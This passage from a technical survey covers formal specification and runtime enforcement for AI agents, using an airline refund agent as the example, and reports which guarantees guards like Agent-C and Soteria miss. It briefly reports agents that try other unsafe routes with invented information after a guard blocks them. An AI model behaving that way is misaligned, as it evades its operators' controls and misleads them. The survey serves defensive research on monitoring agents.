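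- Aᵢ ○φ means that agent i is able to make φ true in its next state.
- P⁰·⁷ ◇φ means that φ will eventually be true with a probability of 70%.

Under the formula, if the agent believes that the customer will eventually have her refund and is able to bring this about in the next step, there is a 70% chance that she will get it. In their English version, Fisher and colleagues state that agent i will satisfy φ, but no agent appears on the right-hand side of the formula, so a payment by a clerk would also count.

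"Able" also needs a definition. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a person who can dial every combination of a safe is able to open it, but knows how to open it only if she knows the right combination. The refund agent can call refund(7, x) with any amount x, so in one sense it is able to pay the correct refund before looking up the price.

### Running a specification as a program

Fisher and colleagues list several uses for an agent's specification. People can prove properties from it, check code against it, or refine it into a more detailed one, as in the earlier sections. They can also divide the work it describes among several agents, or execute the specification directly.

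Synthesis constructs a program from the specification in advance, roughly as a compiler would. In direct execution, an interpreter reads the specification's rules during the run and picks actions that keep them true. Wooldridge and Ciancarini compare this to a game in which the agent and its environment take turns adding to a trace, and the agent loses if the specification ever becomes false.

Concurrent METATEM is a language that works like this. Each rule has a condition on the past and a consequence for the present or future. The interpreter compares the conditions with a record of the run so far, and when one matches, the agent must try to make the consequence true. Wooldridge and Ciancarini give the rules for an agent that hands out a resource. Adapted to refunds, they become:

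1. If a customer has asked, eventually pay that customer.
2. Don't pay a customer who has not asked since their last payment.
3. Don't pay two customers at the same time.

Suppose Ann and Ben ask at the same moment:

| Step | New requests | Payment | Customers still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, Ben | none | Ann, Ben |
| 2 | none | Ann | Ben |
| 3 | none | Ben | none |
| 4 | none | none | none |

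After step 1, rule 1 obliges the agent to pay both customers, but rule 3 allows only one payment at a time. The rules don't determine which customer to pay first, so the interpreter has to choose. At step 4, rule 2 forbids any further payment.

The interpreter can choose badly. Suppose the airline adds a rule against paying more than three steps after a request. An interpreter that treats "eventually" as permission to wait may let the three steps pass, after which no continuation satisfies all the rules. A synthesis algorithm would rule out such a delay before the run. It would also show that no agent can satisfy the rules if four customers ask at once. According to Fisher and colleagues, researchers have developed heuristics that help interpreters avoid dead ends, and direct execution often works where automatic synthesis isn't possible. But Wooldridge and Ciancarini point out that no method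 can execute every specification in a language as expressive as first-order logic.

### Deriving what a group will do

When several agents replace one, their specifications together should imply the original. That usually fails unless the proof also includes what their surroundings contribute. Fisher and colleagues write this contribution as Υ (upsilon) and require a proof of:

(SPEC_A ∧ SPEC_B ∧ SPEC_C ∧ Υ) ⇒ SPEC

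In one example, agent A talks at the start. Agent B eventually snores if it hears something, and agent C shouts in the next step if it is annoyed. The context guarantees that talk eventually leads to hearing and that snoring eventually leads to annoyance, so there will eventually be a shout. If the same agents move to a context without these guarantees, the shout can no longer be derived.

Fisher and colleagues treat a context, or a whole group, as an agent too. Each agent has an external specification, X_SPEC, which states what others can rely on, and an internal one, N_SPEC, which constrains the agents inside it. An agent may advertise an X_SPEC only if it follows from these three things together:

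- the agent's own specification
- the X_SPEC of every agent inside it
- the N_SPEC of every context that it belongs to

These must also be consistent with one another.

The rule also shows what a group can still promise when its membership changes. For example, the members of a tea-making group can fetch water, boil it and get tea. If the member that fetches water leaves, the group can no longer advertise that it will eventually make tea. But it can still prove, and therefore advertise, that it will eventually make tea if someone provides the ability to fetch water.

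The derivation assumes that every agent obeys the constraints of any context it enters. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the agents' autonomy. A context can leave them more freedom by setting a shared goal without prescribing how to reach it.

### Which states of a program count as beliefs?

None of these formulas specifies which part of the refund agent's program holds its beliefs. Wooldridge and Ciancarini say that possible-worlds semantics is generally "ungrounded", because there is usually no precise relation between the worlds and the states of an actual computer. Without that relation, nobody can determine whether a given program satisfies G (refund → B valid).

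Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling solved this problem for knowledge by defining it in terms of a finite machine's states. Under their definition, a machine knows a statement if it is true in every situation in which the machine could be in its present state. The machine can't distinguish those situations, so its state carries only the information about the world that they have in common. Their program RULER used this definition to build a machine from a specification of what it should know.

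Suppose the refund agent remembers only whether the record shows "cancelled". If clerks never make mistakes, an agent that remembers "cancelled" knows that the airline cancelled the flight. If a clerk can make even one mistake in a million entries, the agent could remember "cancelled" when the flight went ahead, so it doesn't know that the flight was cancelled. A rule that it may refund only claims it knows to be valid would then forbid every refund. Under this definition an agent can never know something false, so the definition can't describe the misled agent in the first table. It makes logical omniscience harmless, though, because it describes the information a state carries and doesn't imply that the machine has worked out every consequence.

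The alternative is to read beliefs from the program's data. Programmers write some agents in languages with explicit stores for beliefs, goals and plans. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, define the formulas as follows:

- The agent believes f if f follows from its stored beliefs by the language's own inference procedure.
- It has the goal f if f is in its set of goals.
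- It intends f if f is one of its goals and it has selected a plan to achieve it.

These beliefs can be false, and they include only the consequences that the program's inference procedure derives. However, their meaning depends on how the programmer wrote the code. If the code stores "invalid" whenever a customer is rude, then by this definition the agent believes the claim is invalid, even though the entry has nothing to do with the flight. The entry still needs a designation in Jackson's sense, an informal statement of what it refers to in the world.

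### Checking beliefs with AJPF

Dennis and colleagues built this definition into AJPF, a model checker for agent programs. It extends Java PathFinder, which runs a Java program through every order in which its parallel parts can execute and every outcome of each choice left open. AJPF checks the program itself, so users don't have to write a separate description of it.

After an agent completes a reasoning cycle, AJPF looks up the relevant beliefs, goals and intentions and uses them to advance an automaton for the property being checked. These properties can't refer to an agent's beliefs about another agent's beliefs.

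One case study concerns two robots, supposedly on Mars, that clear two pieces of rubbish from a five-by-five grid. One robot finds the rubbish and carries it to the other, which burns it. Dennis and colleagues checked that the first robot eventually intends to continue its search while believing that it is checking the grid. Earlier work had verified the same property with Spin, a widely used model checker, and with Java PathFinder:

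| Method | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Spin, earlier work | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
| Java PathFinder, earlier work | 236,946 | 18 hours |
| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

Spin examined over 5,000 states per second, while AJPF examined fewer than one because each step of an agent takes many Java instructions, which Java PathFinder executes slowly. The number of states also grew exponentially as Dennis and colleagues added agents to their other examples. However, AJPF works with several agent languages, whereas the earlier method required a separate translation for each.

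*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) uses AJPF to show that the agent controlling a vehicle in a convoy never deliberately chooses an option that ends in an unsafe state. AJPF could not handle timing and needed too much computation to verify the whole system, so the paper uses another model checker, Uppaal, for the timing.

### Duties that arise when an agent breaks another duty

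Deontic logic adds an operator O for "it ought to be that". In the standard version, O p is true if p is true in every ideal world, meaning every world in which the agent fulfils all its duties. Singh and colleagues give its main axiom as O p → ¬O ¬p, which means that the agent never has both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that this logic has trouble with duties that apply only after someone has broken another duty. Here is his puzzle in terms of refunds, with r for "the agent pays the refund" and n for "the agent sends a notice that the money is coming":

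1. The agent ought to pay the refund: O r.
2. It ought to be that if the agent pays, it sends the notice: O (r → n).
3. If the agent doesn't pay, it ought not to send the notice: ¬r → O ¬n.
4. The agent doesn't pay: ¬r.

The four statements are consistent in English, and an airline could adopt the first three as policy, but their formal versions contradict each other. By statement 1, the agent pays in every ideal world. By statement 2, it sends the notice in every ideal world where it pays. It therefore sends the notice in every ideal world, which gives O n. Statements 3 and 4 give O ¬n, and the axiom rules out having both O n and O ¬n.

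Rewriting the conditionals removes the contradiction but loses part of the meaning. In English, none of the four statements follows from the others. But if statement 2 becomes r → O n, it follows from statement 4 alone, because an implication with a false condition is true. If statement 3 becomes O (¬r → ¬n), it follows from statement 1, because the agent pays in every ideal world.

Ideal worlds contain no broken duties, so they can't show what an agent should do after breaking one. Policies need rules for this case, such as a rule that an agent must report any excessive refund. Dyadic deontic logic makes each duty relative to a circumstance, so O(n | r) and O(¬n | ¬r) can both be true. Adding times also helps if the duty to send the notice ends when the deadline for payment passes, but not if the notice has to go out before the payment.

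LTL can express the duty to report without an obligation operator, as G (excess → F report). But a trace with an excessive refund violates rule 2 whether or not the agent reports it. If the airline wants to treat an agent that reports the refund more leniently, it has to rank the violations or check the two rules separately.

### Social commitments

Munindar Singh and others have developed an alternative that records what one agent owes another. A social commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a promised result:

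C(airline, customer, customer returns the ticket, airline pays 120 within five days)

The airline creates this commitment by making the offer. Once the customer returns the ticket, the payment is due. The airline fulfils the commitment by paying on time and violates it by letting the five days pass without paying, unless the customer first releases the airline from it.

Violating one commitment can trigger another, such as a commitment to pay 20 in compensation. The airline can then owe compensation for failing to pay on time, without contradiction. Chisholm's duties about the notice become two commitments with opposite conditions, and only one of them comes due, depending on what the agent does.

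This approach also avoids the grounding problem, since anyone who can see the messages and payments can determine the status of a commitment. If a standard instead defines an honest message as one the sender believes, it is difficult to enforce when the sender is another company's agent. But commitments don't cover everything in the belief rule. An airline that pays a valid claim by accident has fulfilled its commitment, even if its agent believed the claim was invalid.

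### Agents without a belief store

A large language model has no declared belief store, so AJPF's definition doesn't apply to it directly. The software around the model can keep one, for example a table of what each lookup returned. Ordinary code can then enforce a precise rule such as "The agent refunds only if the table shows a cancelled flight". But the table holds the beliefs of the surrounding software, and the language model may choose its next call on some other basis. If the model outputs "I believe this claim is valid", that statement may not reflect what led to the call either.

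Researchers also train classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal activations, whether the model treats a statement as true. These estimates can be wrong, whereas AJPF's reading of a belief store is correct by definition.

The definition through indistinguishable situations applies more easily. Two situations are indistinguishable to the model if it receives exactly the same text in both, so it can know only what is true in every situation that could produce that text. This limits what the model could work out but doesn't show what it did work out, since a model with the flight record in its input may still overlook it.

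Engineers could also restrict the language model to translating customers' messages into a few formal statements, such as "the customer claims that the airline cancelled the flight", and leave the decision to an agent program with explicit beliefs and plans. AJPF could then check the program's decisions for every combination of statements the language model might supply, including mistaken ones. The check would again show only that the program decides correctly given its beliefs, so a mistranslated message could still lead to a wrong refund. The agent would also lose much of the flexibility that makes language models attractive.

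Checking social commitments doesn't require access to the model's internal states, but someone has to identify the commitments in ordinary conversation. If an airline's agent tells a customer "You should have your money by Friday," that could be a promise or a forecast, and the airline has to decide which before a monitor can report a violation.

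## Specifying and enforcing the conduct of language-model agents

Nobody has a usable formal description of how a large language model chooses its next call. Designers of formal guards for language-model agents therefore assume that the model may propose any call at any time. They then specify which sequences of calls the surrounding software allows. AgentVerify, a system reviewed by Dantas and colleagues, makes this assumption explicit by treating the language model as an oracle that can give any answer, inside a state machine that restricts what happens next.

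Such a guarantee holds even if the model is confused or manipulated. But a sequence of tool calls doesn't include what the agent tells the customer, so these guards don't stop the agent from promising money it never sends.

### Rules for a single call

The simplest designs check each call by itself. In AgentSpec, which Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun published in 2025, a rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. A rule for the refund agent could be triggered by a call to refund, check whether the amount exceeds the remaining balance, and block the call if it does. Other responses include logging the call or redirecting the agent. Checking a rule takes milliseconds. According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents, eliminated every hazardous action by agents with a physical or simulated body, and made agents that drive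 cars fully compliant.

Other researchers got weaker results with AgentSpec. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) translated their own rules for three benchmarks into AgentSpec's format. Between 46.5% and 93.0% of tasks ended without a violation, depending on the model and the benchmark. They were comparing AgentSpec with their own system, Soteria, and AgentSpec's designers might have written better rules. The format may also have contributed to the weaker results. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) groups AgentSpec with defences that evaluate conditions on tool calls, and contrasts these with monitors that check a whole trace against a temporal specification.

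Commercial permission languages also decide one request at a time. In Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, an airline could write:

permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= resource.remaining };

Here "principal" is whoever makes the request, "resource" is the reservation, and "context" holds further facts about the request. Cedar refuses a request unless some "permit" rule matches it, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides every permit. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, can check tool calls against Cedar rules before they reach the tools. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a simpler notation. Users list the tools and commands that the agent may use freely, must ask before using, or may not use, and a match on the forbidden list overrides the others.

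The Cedar rule above enforces rule 2 if the database records the remaining balance correctly. Cedar does not store earlier requests, so it can enforce rule 1 only if other software records each lookup and supplies that record with the request. The guarantee then also depends on that software. Because the language is so small, a solver can analyse the rules before anyone uses them, as Google's verifier does for CEL.

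### Rules for the history of calls

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, whose rules can refer to earlier calls, their results and the current contents of a database. In its language, rule 1 becomes:

Before(refund(reservation = r₁), True, lookup(reservation = r₂), r₁ == r₂)

Before the agent refunds a reservation r₁, it must have looked up a reservation r₂, and r₁ and r₂ must be the same. "True" makes the rule apply to every refund, and replacing it with a condition could limit the rule to large refunds. Rule 3 has the same form but uses "After" instead of "Before", so after the agent cancels a reservation, it must refund that same reservation.

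Rules about the database use read-only functions that the tools' developers supply. For example, before a shop's agent may open an order, it must have successfully searched for the customer's ID, and the ID must belong to the order's owner. An airline could enforce rule 2 with a function that returns the remaining balance.

When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic. The solver Z3 then searches for a continuation of the trace that satisfies every rule. It finds none for trace B once the agent proposes refund, because no later call can put a lookup before that refund.

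How Agent-C handles the rejected call depends on the model. With an open-weight model, which runs on the developer's own machines, Agent-C discards the text of the call, makes the same call less likely and lets the model generate another from that point. The model might then produce lookup(7), after which the refund complies. Companies that offer models only through their servers don't provide the probabilities this requires, so with those models Agent-C sends the whole request again. After a fixed number of failures, it abandons the step and adds an error message to the model's input.

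#### What the compliance theorem covers

Let τ be the trace so far and Ψ the specification. Kamath and colleagues define τ as compliant if τ ∧ Ψ is satisfiable, which means that at least one finite trace begins with τ and satisfies Ψ. They prove two statements:

- If τ is compliant and Agent-C returns a call c, then τ followed by c is compliant.
- Every session that ends with Agent-C's marker for a safe ending is compliant.

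The proof is short because Agent-C returns a call only after the solver has found a suitable continuation. The exception is the error message, which Agent-C records as a call that does nothing and that no rule mentions. If the solver times out, Agent-C rejects the call, so a slow solver can obstruct the agent but can't allow a violation.

The second statement doesn't cover sessions that end in an error. Suppose the agent stops after trace C and writes a closing message. The solver finds that the session can't end there without breaking rule 3. Agent-C then marks the ending as an error, but no step of the algorithm pays the missing refund.

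The first statement is also weaker than it may seem, because the solver may choose any future calls and results that satisfy the rules. After a cancellation, it can assume that a refund will follow, even if the payment system is down. Compliance therefore means only that some sequence of future calls and results would satisfy the rules, whereas a realisable specification guarantees that the agent has a way to satisfy them whatever the environment does.

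The theorem also assumes that no other process changes the database, so it doesn't rule out two simultaneous sessions that each refund the full price. For policies that require the customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues added a tool that the agent uses to record that the customer has agreed. The theorem guarantees that the agent makes this record before it takes the action, but not that the record is true.

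#### One set of rules for scoring, blocking and training

Elkoussy and Perez use the same temporal rules for three purposes. Their language, AgentLTL, adds variables to LTL, so that one rule can cover every reservation the agent cancels. During a run, the rules can block calls that definitely violate them. After a run, they give a score:

score = 1 − (weight of the broken rules ÷ weight of all the rules)

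Suppose the airline gives rules 1 and 2 a weight of 2 each and rule 3 a weight of 1. If the sessions are finished, trace A scores 1, trace B 0.6 and trace C 0.8. The airline has to choose the weights, and with these, a careless refund counts as twice as bad as a missing one.

The score serves as a reward in training. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 300 examples. On types of task absent from the training data, its accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5 points. The score made up only half of the reward, and the rest came from correct answers and similarity to a reference trace, so the rules alone may not explain the gains. The tasks were also artificial, with tools that performed simple arithmetic under names such as "tool_a". Training of this kind makes violations rarer but does not rule any out.

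AgentLTL can also require that every name, file path or number in an agent's answer appear in the result of some tool call. Such rules need good records, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* concludes that enforcement based on history requires both trustworthy information about where each value came from and benchmarks that record the necessary details. The paper tests monitors on runs that other researchers had recorded, including about 36,700 from AgentDojo, a security benchmark for agents, and 483 attack chains from another collection, STAC.

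### Checking a plan before the first call

A guard that checks calls one at a time may block an agent when it is too late to recover. Soteria therefore has the language model write a plan, and checks the plan before the agent calls any tool. Its rules are first-order formulas about traces. Rule 1 becomes:

∀c: refund(r, amount). ∃c′: lookup(r′). c′ ≺ c ∧ r′ = r

The first-order formula requires that for every refund call c there is an earlier lookup call c′ (c′ ≺ c) for the same reservation. The earlier LTL formula, (¬refund) W lookup, had atoms for reservation 7 only, so the airline would have needed a copy for each reservation. The first-order formula covers all reservations, and an agent that looks up reservation 7 but refunds reservation 8 violates it.

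Soteria's rules can also require that a value come from a particular source. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a refund amount must derive from an earlier lookup of the reservation. This excludes a made-up amount but doesn't guarantee the right one, since ten times the ticket price also derives from the lookup.

Each tool has a contract as well, with a precondition and a postcondition like those in a Hoare triple. The plan is a diagram of states, joined by tool calls, with conditions that determine which branch the agent takes. Soteria translates it for the program verifier Dafny, which tries to prove three things:

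- Every call meets its tool's precondition.
- The plan can't get stuck. For example, a plan with one branch for bookings less than 24 hours old and another for bookings more than 24 hours old fails, because neither branch covers exactly 24 hours.
- Every path through the plan satisfies the policy rules.

Suppose the plan is to verify the customer, cancel the reservation and pay the refund. Soteria adds a log of calls to the plan that exists only for the proof, and Dafny must prove that rule 1 holds for the log wherever the plan can end. On this path the log contains a refund but no lookup, so the proof fails. Soteria reports the failing rule to the language model, which has eight attempts to repair the plan.

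Smaller plans are easier to verify. In tests with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification when the model could reuse verified plans for standard procedures such as cancellations, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write everything as one plan.

The model can still depart from a verified plan, so a monitor checks each call during the run and blocks any that would break a rule. The model then receives the remaining steps of the plan. A strict mode allows only the calls in the plan. For rule 3, Soteria verifies that a refund follows the cancellation on every successful path. But if the agent abandons the plan after cancelling, the check at the end of the run can only report the missing refund.

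The plan check assumes that the contracts describe the tools correctly. Soteria tests each result against the tool's postcondition and stops the run if the result violates it. It also rejects plans with loops, so a plan can't have the agent retry until the payment system responds.

#### Policies and workflows that stay fixed

Soteria generates a new plan for each task, or for each turn of a conversation. Google's VeriGuard generates one policy for the agent in advance, verifies it against formal contracts, and uses it as a monitor. According to Dantas and colleagues, of the systems they reviewed, VeriGuard comes closest to combining a proof with agents that choose their actions as they go. The proof covers the policy and applies to a run because the monitor enforces that policy. The policy has to be finite and complete before the agent starts, so VeriGuard is better suited to an agent that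 handles refunds than to an assistant with open-ended tasks.

AgentProof checks the workflow that developers build around a language model. Many agents run on software that arranges their steps as a graph. AgentProof can extract this graph from four widely used packages and check its paths against temporal rules, using automata as a model checker does.

In tests on 18 workflows, AgentProof found that 27% had structural defects and 55% violated a rule about human approval. It checked graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. The check covers every path through the graph, but an agent that decides its steps as it runs has no such graph to check.

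### Estimating the risk of a violation

ProbGuard learns a Markov chain from recorded runs, uses it to estimate how likely the current run is to reach a violation, and warns when that probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose 30% of recorded sessions with a cancellation but no lookup went on to a careless refund. If the airline set the threshold at 20%, ProbGuard would warn at the cancellation in trace B, one call before the violation.

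Dantas and colleagues report that ProbGuard warned of violations by driving agents up to 15.84 seconds in advance without false alarms. They also report that it reduced unsafe behaviour by household agents by 65%, while the agents still completed 80% of their tasks. Its mathematical guarantee limits the error of its estimates when there are enough recorded runs and new customers behave like the recorded ones.

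### Task success under enforcement

An agent that calls no tools can satisfy all four of the airline's rules, so compliance alone is weak evidence that a guard is useful. Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and on 34 more in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. Across all tasks, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since replaced by newer models.

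The theorem predicts the 100% result. More surprisingly, GPT-5's success on the ordinary tasks also rose, from 71.0% to 73.6% in retail and from 38.0% to 42.8% in the airline tasks. But Kamath and colleagues count a task as a success only if the agent completes it and follows the policy. An unguarded agent that pays the right refund without the required lookup gets no credit. A guard can therefore raise the score by making the agent do the lookup, even if no additional customer gets a refund.

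*The Verifier Tax* (2026) also separates safe successes from unsafe ones, and its results on τ-bench are far worse. The guard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that models process and customers pay for. Dantas and colleagues attribute the low success rate to agents trying other unsafe routes after a block, often with invented information, and getting stuck when the guard blocked those too.

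#### Does replacing a call explain the difference?

Dantas and colleagues attribute Agent-C's higher success to its replacing a forbidden call with a permitted one. Kamath and colleagues' own tables allow a partial test of this explanation. They ran Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, under several guards. These are the shares of ordinary tasks that it completed within the policy:

| Guard | What happens after a forbidden call | Retail | Airline |
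|---|---|---|---|
| None | The call goes ahead | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call | If the judge notices, it rejects the call | 7.2% | 16.8% |
| AgentSpec | If a rule applies, it rejects the call | 29.4% | 26.7% |
| Agent-C, new request | The model gets the whole request again | 36.5% | 36.7% |
| Agent-C, partial rewriting | The model rewrites the call | 42.1% | 39.3% |

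AgentSpec only rejected calls in this test, yet it accounts for more than half of the improvement over no guard. With the larger Qwen3-32B, it did slightly better than Agent-C on the airline tasks (38.7% compared with 35.8%). Replacing calls seems to help, but an agent can also recover from a rejection if it learns why the call failed. The comparison is imperfect because AgentSpec also let more violations through, and those tasks count as failures.

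Soteria's tests support the same conclusion. With plans but no monitor, Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of the airline tasks, but only 38% without a violation. Adding the monitor, which blocks calls but doesn't replace them, raised the share completed without a violation to 62%. After each block, the model still had the remaining steps of the plan to guide it.

How a guard blocks calls also matters. Elkoussy and Perez compared two guards. One blocks a call with a warning but lets it through if the agent insists, and the other ends the run after three violations of the same rule. The warnings improved compliance for five of seven models. Ending the run was worse than every other setting for four of them, including no guard, because the agent had no chance to recover.

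The content of the rules is at least as plausible an explanation for the difference. Agent-C's rule for opening an order compares the customer's ID with the owner in the database, so invented information doesn't satisfy it. *The Verifier Tax* proposes a similar remedy, "Strict Grounding Gates", for the failures it found. The choice of models may also have contributed, because that study used two small ones, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and small models have a low baseline, as the first row of the table shows. But size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-8B is smaller than either and reached about 40% with Agent-C.

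Dantas and colleagues hypothesize a further mechanism. Models see few refused calls in training, so a refusal may put the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it errs more often, and each error leads to another unfamiliar situation. If ε is the chance of an error at each step, the number of errors over T steps could grow in proportion to T²ε instead of Tε, so doubling the length of a session could quadruple the errors. Nobody has tested this on guarded agents, or compared blocking and replacing with the same model, rules and tasks.

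#### The gain from a verified plan

Soteria achieved the highest success rates in its designers' tests, which covered 207 tasks and four models, and none of its runs violated a rule. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of the airline tasks within the rules, compared with 56.0% under the best alternative, and 90.4% of the retail tasks, compared with 46.5%.

Much of the retail gain had little to do with safety. Without a guard, Opus often collected all the information it needed but didn't act on it, and it passed 23 tasks to a human. The plan specified which action to take next.

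Some of these gains may be smaller than they look, because the main results come from one attempt at each task. When He and colleagues repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer attempts at planning, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Soteria was also expensive to use in conversations. With GPT-5.4-mini, an airline task cost 12.5 cents, about four times as much as without a guard.

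The perfect compliance figure mainly confirms that the monitor works, because He and colleagues counted violations of the same formal rules that the monitor enforces. While auditing the results, they found and corrected rules that they had encoded wrongly or left out.

### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues grade nine claims from the literature with GRADE, a scheme from medicine with four levels of certainty. Seven claims receive the lowest level, Very Low, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These include the claims that enforcement can achieve 100% compliance in closed domains, that it lowers safe task success, and that ProbGuard raises no false alarms. The two claims rated Moderate are that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark, and that language models usually produce grammatical formulas when translating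 English into temporal logic.

Each claim starts at High and drops one level for each of these problems it has: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, a narrow setting, and imprecision. The claim that enforcement lowers safe success drops three levels because it rests on a single study, which used one benchmark and gives no margin of error.

The same three deductions apply to the claim about 100% compliance, but the one for weak studies seems harsh. Under the review's criteria, a study is weak if its code is unreleased, it tests only one family of models, or it doesn't report how results vary between runs. Kamath and colleagues released their code, tested three families and reported the variation. The other supporting study, on AgentSpec, may be weaker. The objection that the setting is narrow is fair for both studies, because a shop or an airline desk has a short list of tools and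 a written policy.

The grading is lenient in another respect. GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low, but Dantas and colleagues start at High because benchmark tests are more controlled. They advise readers who prefer the stricter rule to lower every rating by one level. But Low is two levels below High, so the stricter rule would also lower the two Moderate claims to Very Low.

The review's method has weaknesses, most of which Dantas and colleagues disclose. One person selected the studies and did not keep the individual records. The team repeated the search four months later and found only 13 of the review's 38 studies. Three members of the team judged the 37 records from the new search and largely agreed with one another. All three would have included 11 studies missing from the review, ten of which were available at the time of the original search. The team also could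 not estimate how many unsuccessful guards went unpublished.

Dantas and colleagues make at least one error. They write that none of the studies reports how enforcement affects the time a task takes, and they list Agent-C's overhead as not quantified. But Kamath and colleagues measured it for Qwen3-32B, which took an average of 480 seconds on an ordinary task with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a guard.

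## Whether a formal specification says what was meant

An airline can prove that its agent satisfies a rule and still have the wrong rule. The proof completes verification, but it cannot complete validation, which is checking whether the rule expresses what the airline wants. This is because a proof derives a formula from other formulas, and the airline's wish that its agent look before it pays is not a formula. That wish exists in an English policy, in the habits of experienced employees, and in what managers would say if someone described a case to them.

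An engineer could write the intended requirement as a second formula and prove that the specification entails it, but someone would then have to compare the second formula with the intention. Adding more formulas doesn't remove this step, because a person still has to compare the last one with something informal. Software can help by turning a formula into something people can judge more easily, such as example sessions.

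### A wrong version of rule 1

Suppose an engineer has to formalise "the agent refunds a reservation only after looking it up" and writes:

G (refund → F lookup)

This formula requires a lookup after every refund, and an earlier lookup doesn't count, because F covers only the present position and later ones. The error is easy to miss because the formula mentions the correct two calls and has the same form as rule 3, G (cancel → F refund), which is correct. It also sounds about right when read aloud as "always, a refund implies eventually a lookup".

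Two more traces help show the difference. In trace D the agent looks up the reservation only after paying, while in trace E it looks it up both before and after.

| Trace | Calls | Rule 1 | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | verify, lookup, cancel, refund | true | false |
| B | verify, cancel, refund | false | false |
| C | verify, lookup, cancel | true | true |
| D | verify, cancel, refund, lookup | false | true |
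| E | verify, lookup, cancel, refund, lookup | true | true |

The wrong rule rejects trace A, in which the agent does everything the airline wants, and accepts trace D, in which it pays blindly.

The mistake would also keep the guard around the agent from blocking any refund. A guard can enforce rule 1 by blocking the refund in trace B, but the wrong rule, like rule 3, is a liveness property, so no single call ever breaks it.

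English phrases such as "after looking it up" refer to the past, but the LTL used for the refund rules has no past operators. Some temporal logics add one, often called "once", that means "now or at some earlier position". With it, Rule 1 becomes G (refund → once lookup), which is closer to the English sentence and differs from the wrong rule by one operator.

Specialists also write faulty specifications in real projects, as the audit of Soteria's results and the search for bugs in verified distributed systems showed.

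### How well people judge a specification

Researchers often recommend temporal logic on the grounds that people can read it. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, examined 25 papers that made such claims and found that none had tested its specifications on anyone but its own authors.

They then ran a test themselves, with 62 adults. Some came from a pool of volunteers at MIT and others from research groups in formal methods. Participants saw a position in a game of capture the flag, played on a grid, together with a specification in signal temporal logic that limited the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to bring the flag home and avoid any red players, who never moved. Participants chose one of three answers:

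- Every plan that meets the specification wins.
- No plan can meet the specification.
- Some plan that meets the specification loses.

After instructions and practice questions, each participant judged 30 cases and received a small payment for every correct answer. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%, but answering "valid" every time would give about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

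Participants did lean towards that answer. More often than not, they were right when the specification was valid and wrong when it allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reader could approve the wrong version of rule 1 in the same way, by picturing one good session with a lookup and a refund.

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (correlation 0.28). The 13 who knew the field well were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Replacing the symbols with indented English text made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred it, so unfamiliar notation can't fully explain the errors.

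The experiment was harder than reading one refund rule. The specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols, the game was new to everyone, and participants had to reason about movement on a grid as well as logic. Most had no training, and nobody had software to help, so the result is a poor estimate of how often a professional would approve a bad rule. But participants had to judge whether everything a specification allows is acceptable, as people must in validation.

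### Common misreadings of temporal logic

Other studies examine what people get wrong. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the work reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL. Nobody in the audience noticed, though its members had some knowledge of LTL. Greenman and colleagues then tested students in a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. The questions concerned simple devices, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

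In the main survey, students were wrong 23% of the time when they translated LTL formulas into English, and researchers 15%. When they translated English into LTL, as the author of a rule must, students were wrong 47% of the time and researchers 28%. Eleven more students, who explained their reasoning aloud, had almost the same error rates as the students in the survey. Participants could not test what their formulas meant, so these are error rates for first drafts.

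The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out a G. Without its G, rule 3 becomes cancel → F refund, which requires a refund only if the first call of a session is cancel. Traces A, B and C all start with verify, so the shortened formula is true of all three, including trace C, where the customer never gets her refund.

Students misunderstood "until" in several ways. Half of the students in the main survey, and nine of the eleven who explained their reasoning, read the strong until as the weak one when they translated formulas into English. Others believed that the first formula has to become false when the second becomes true. On that reading, (¬refund) U lookup would require the agent to issue the refund in the same step as the lookup.

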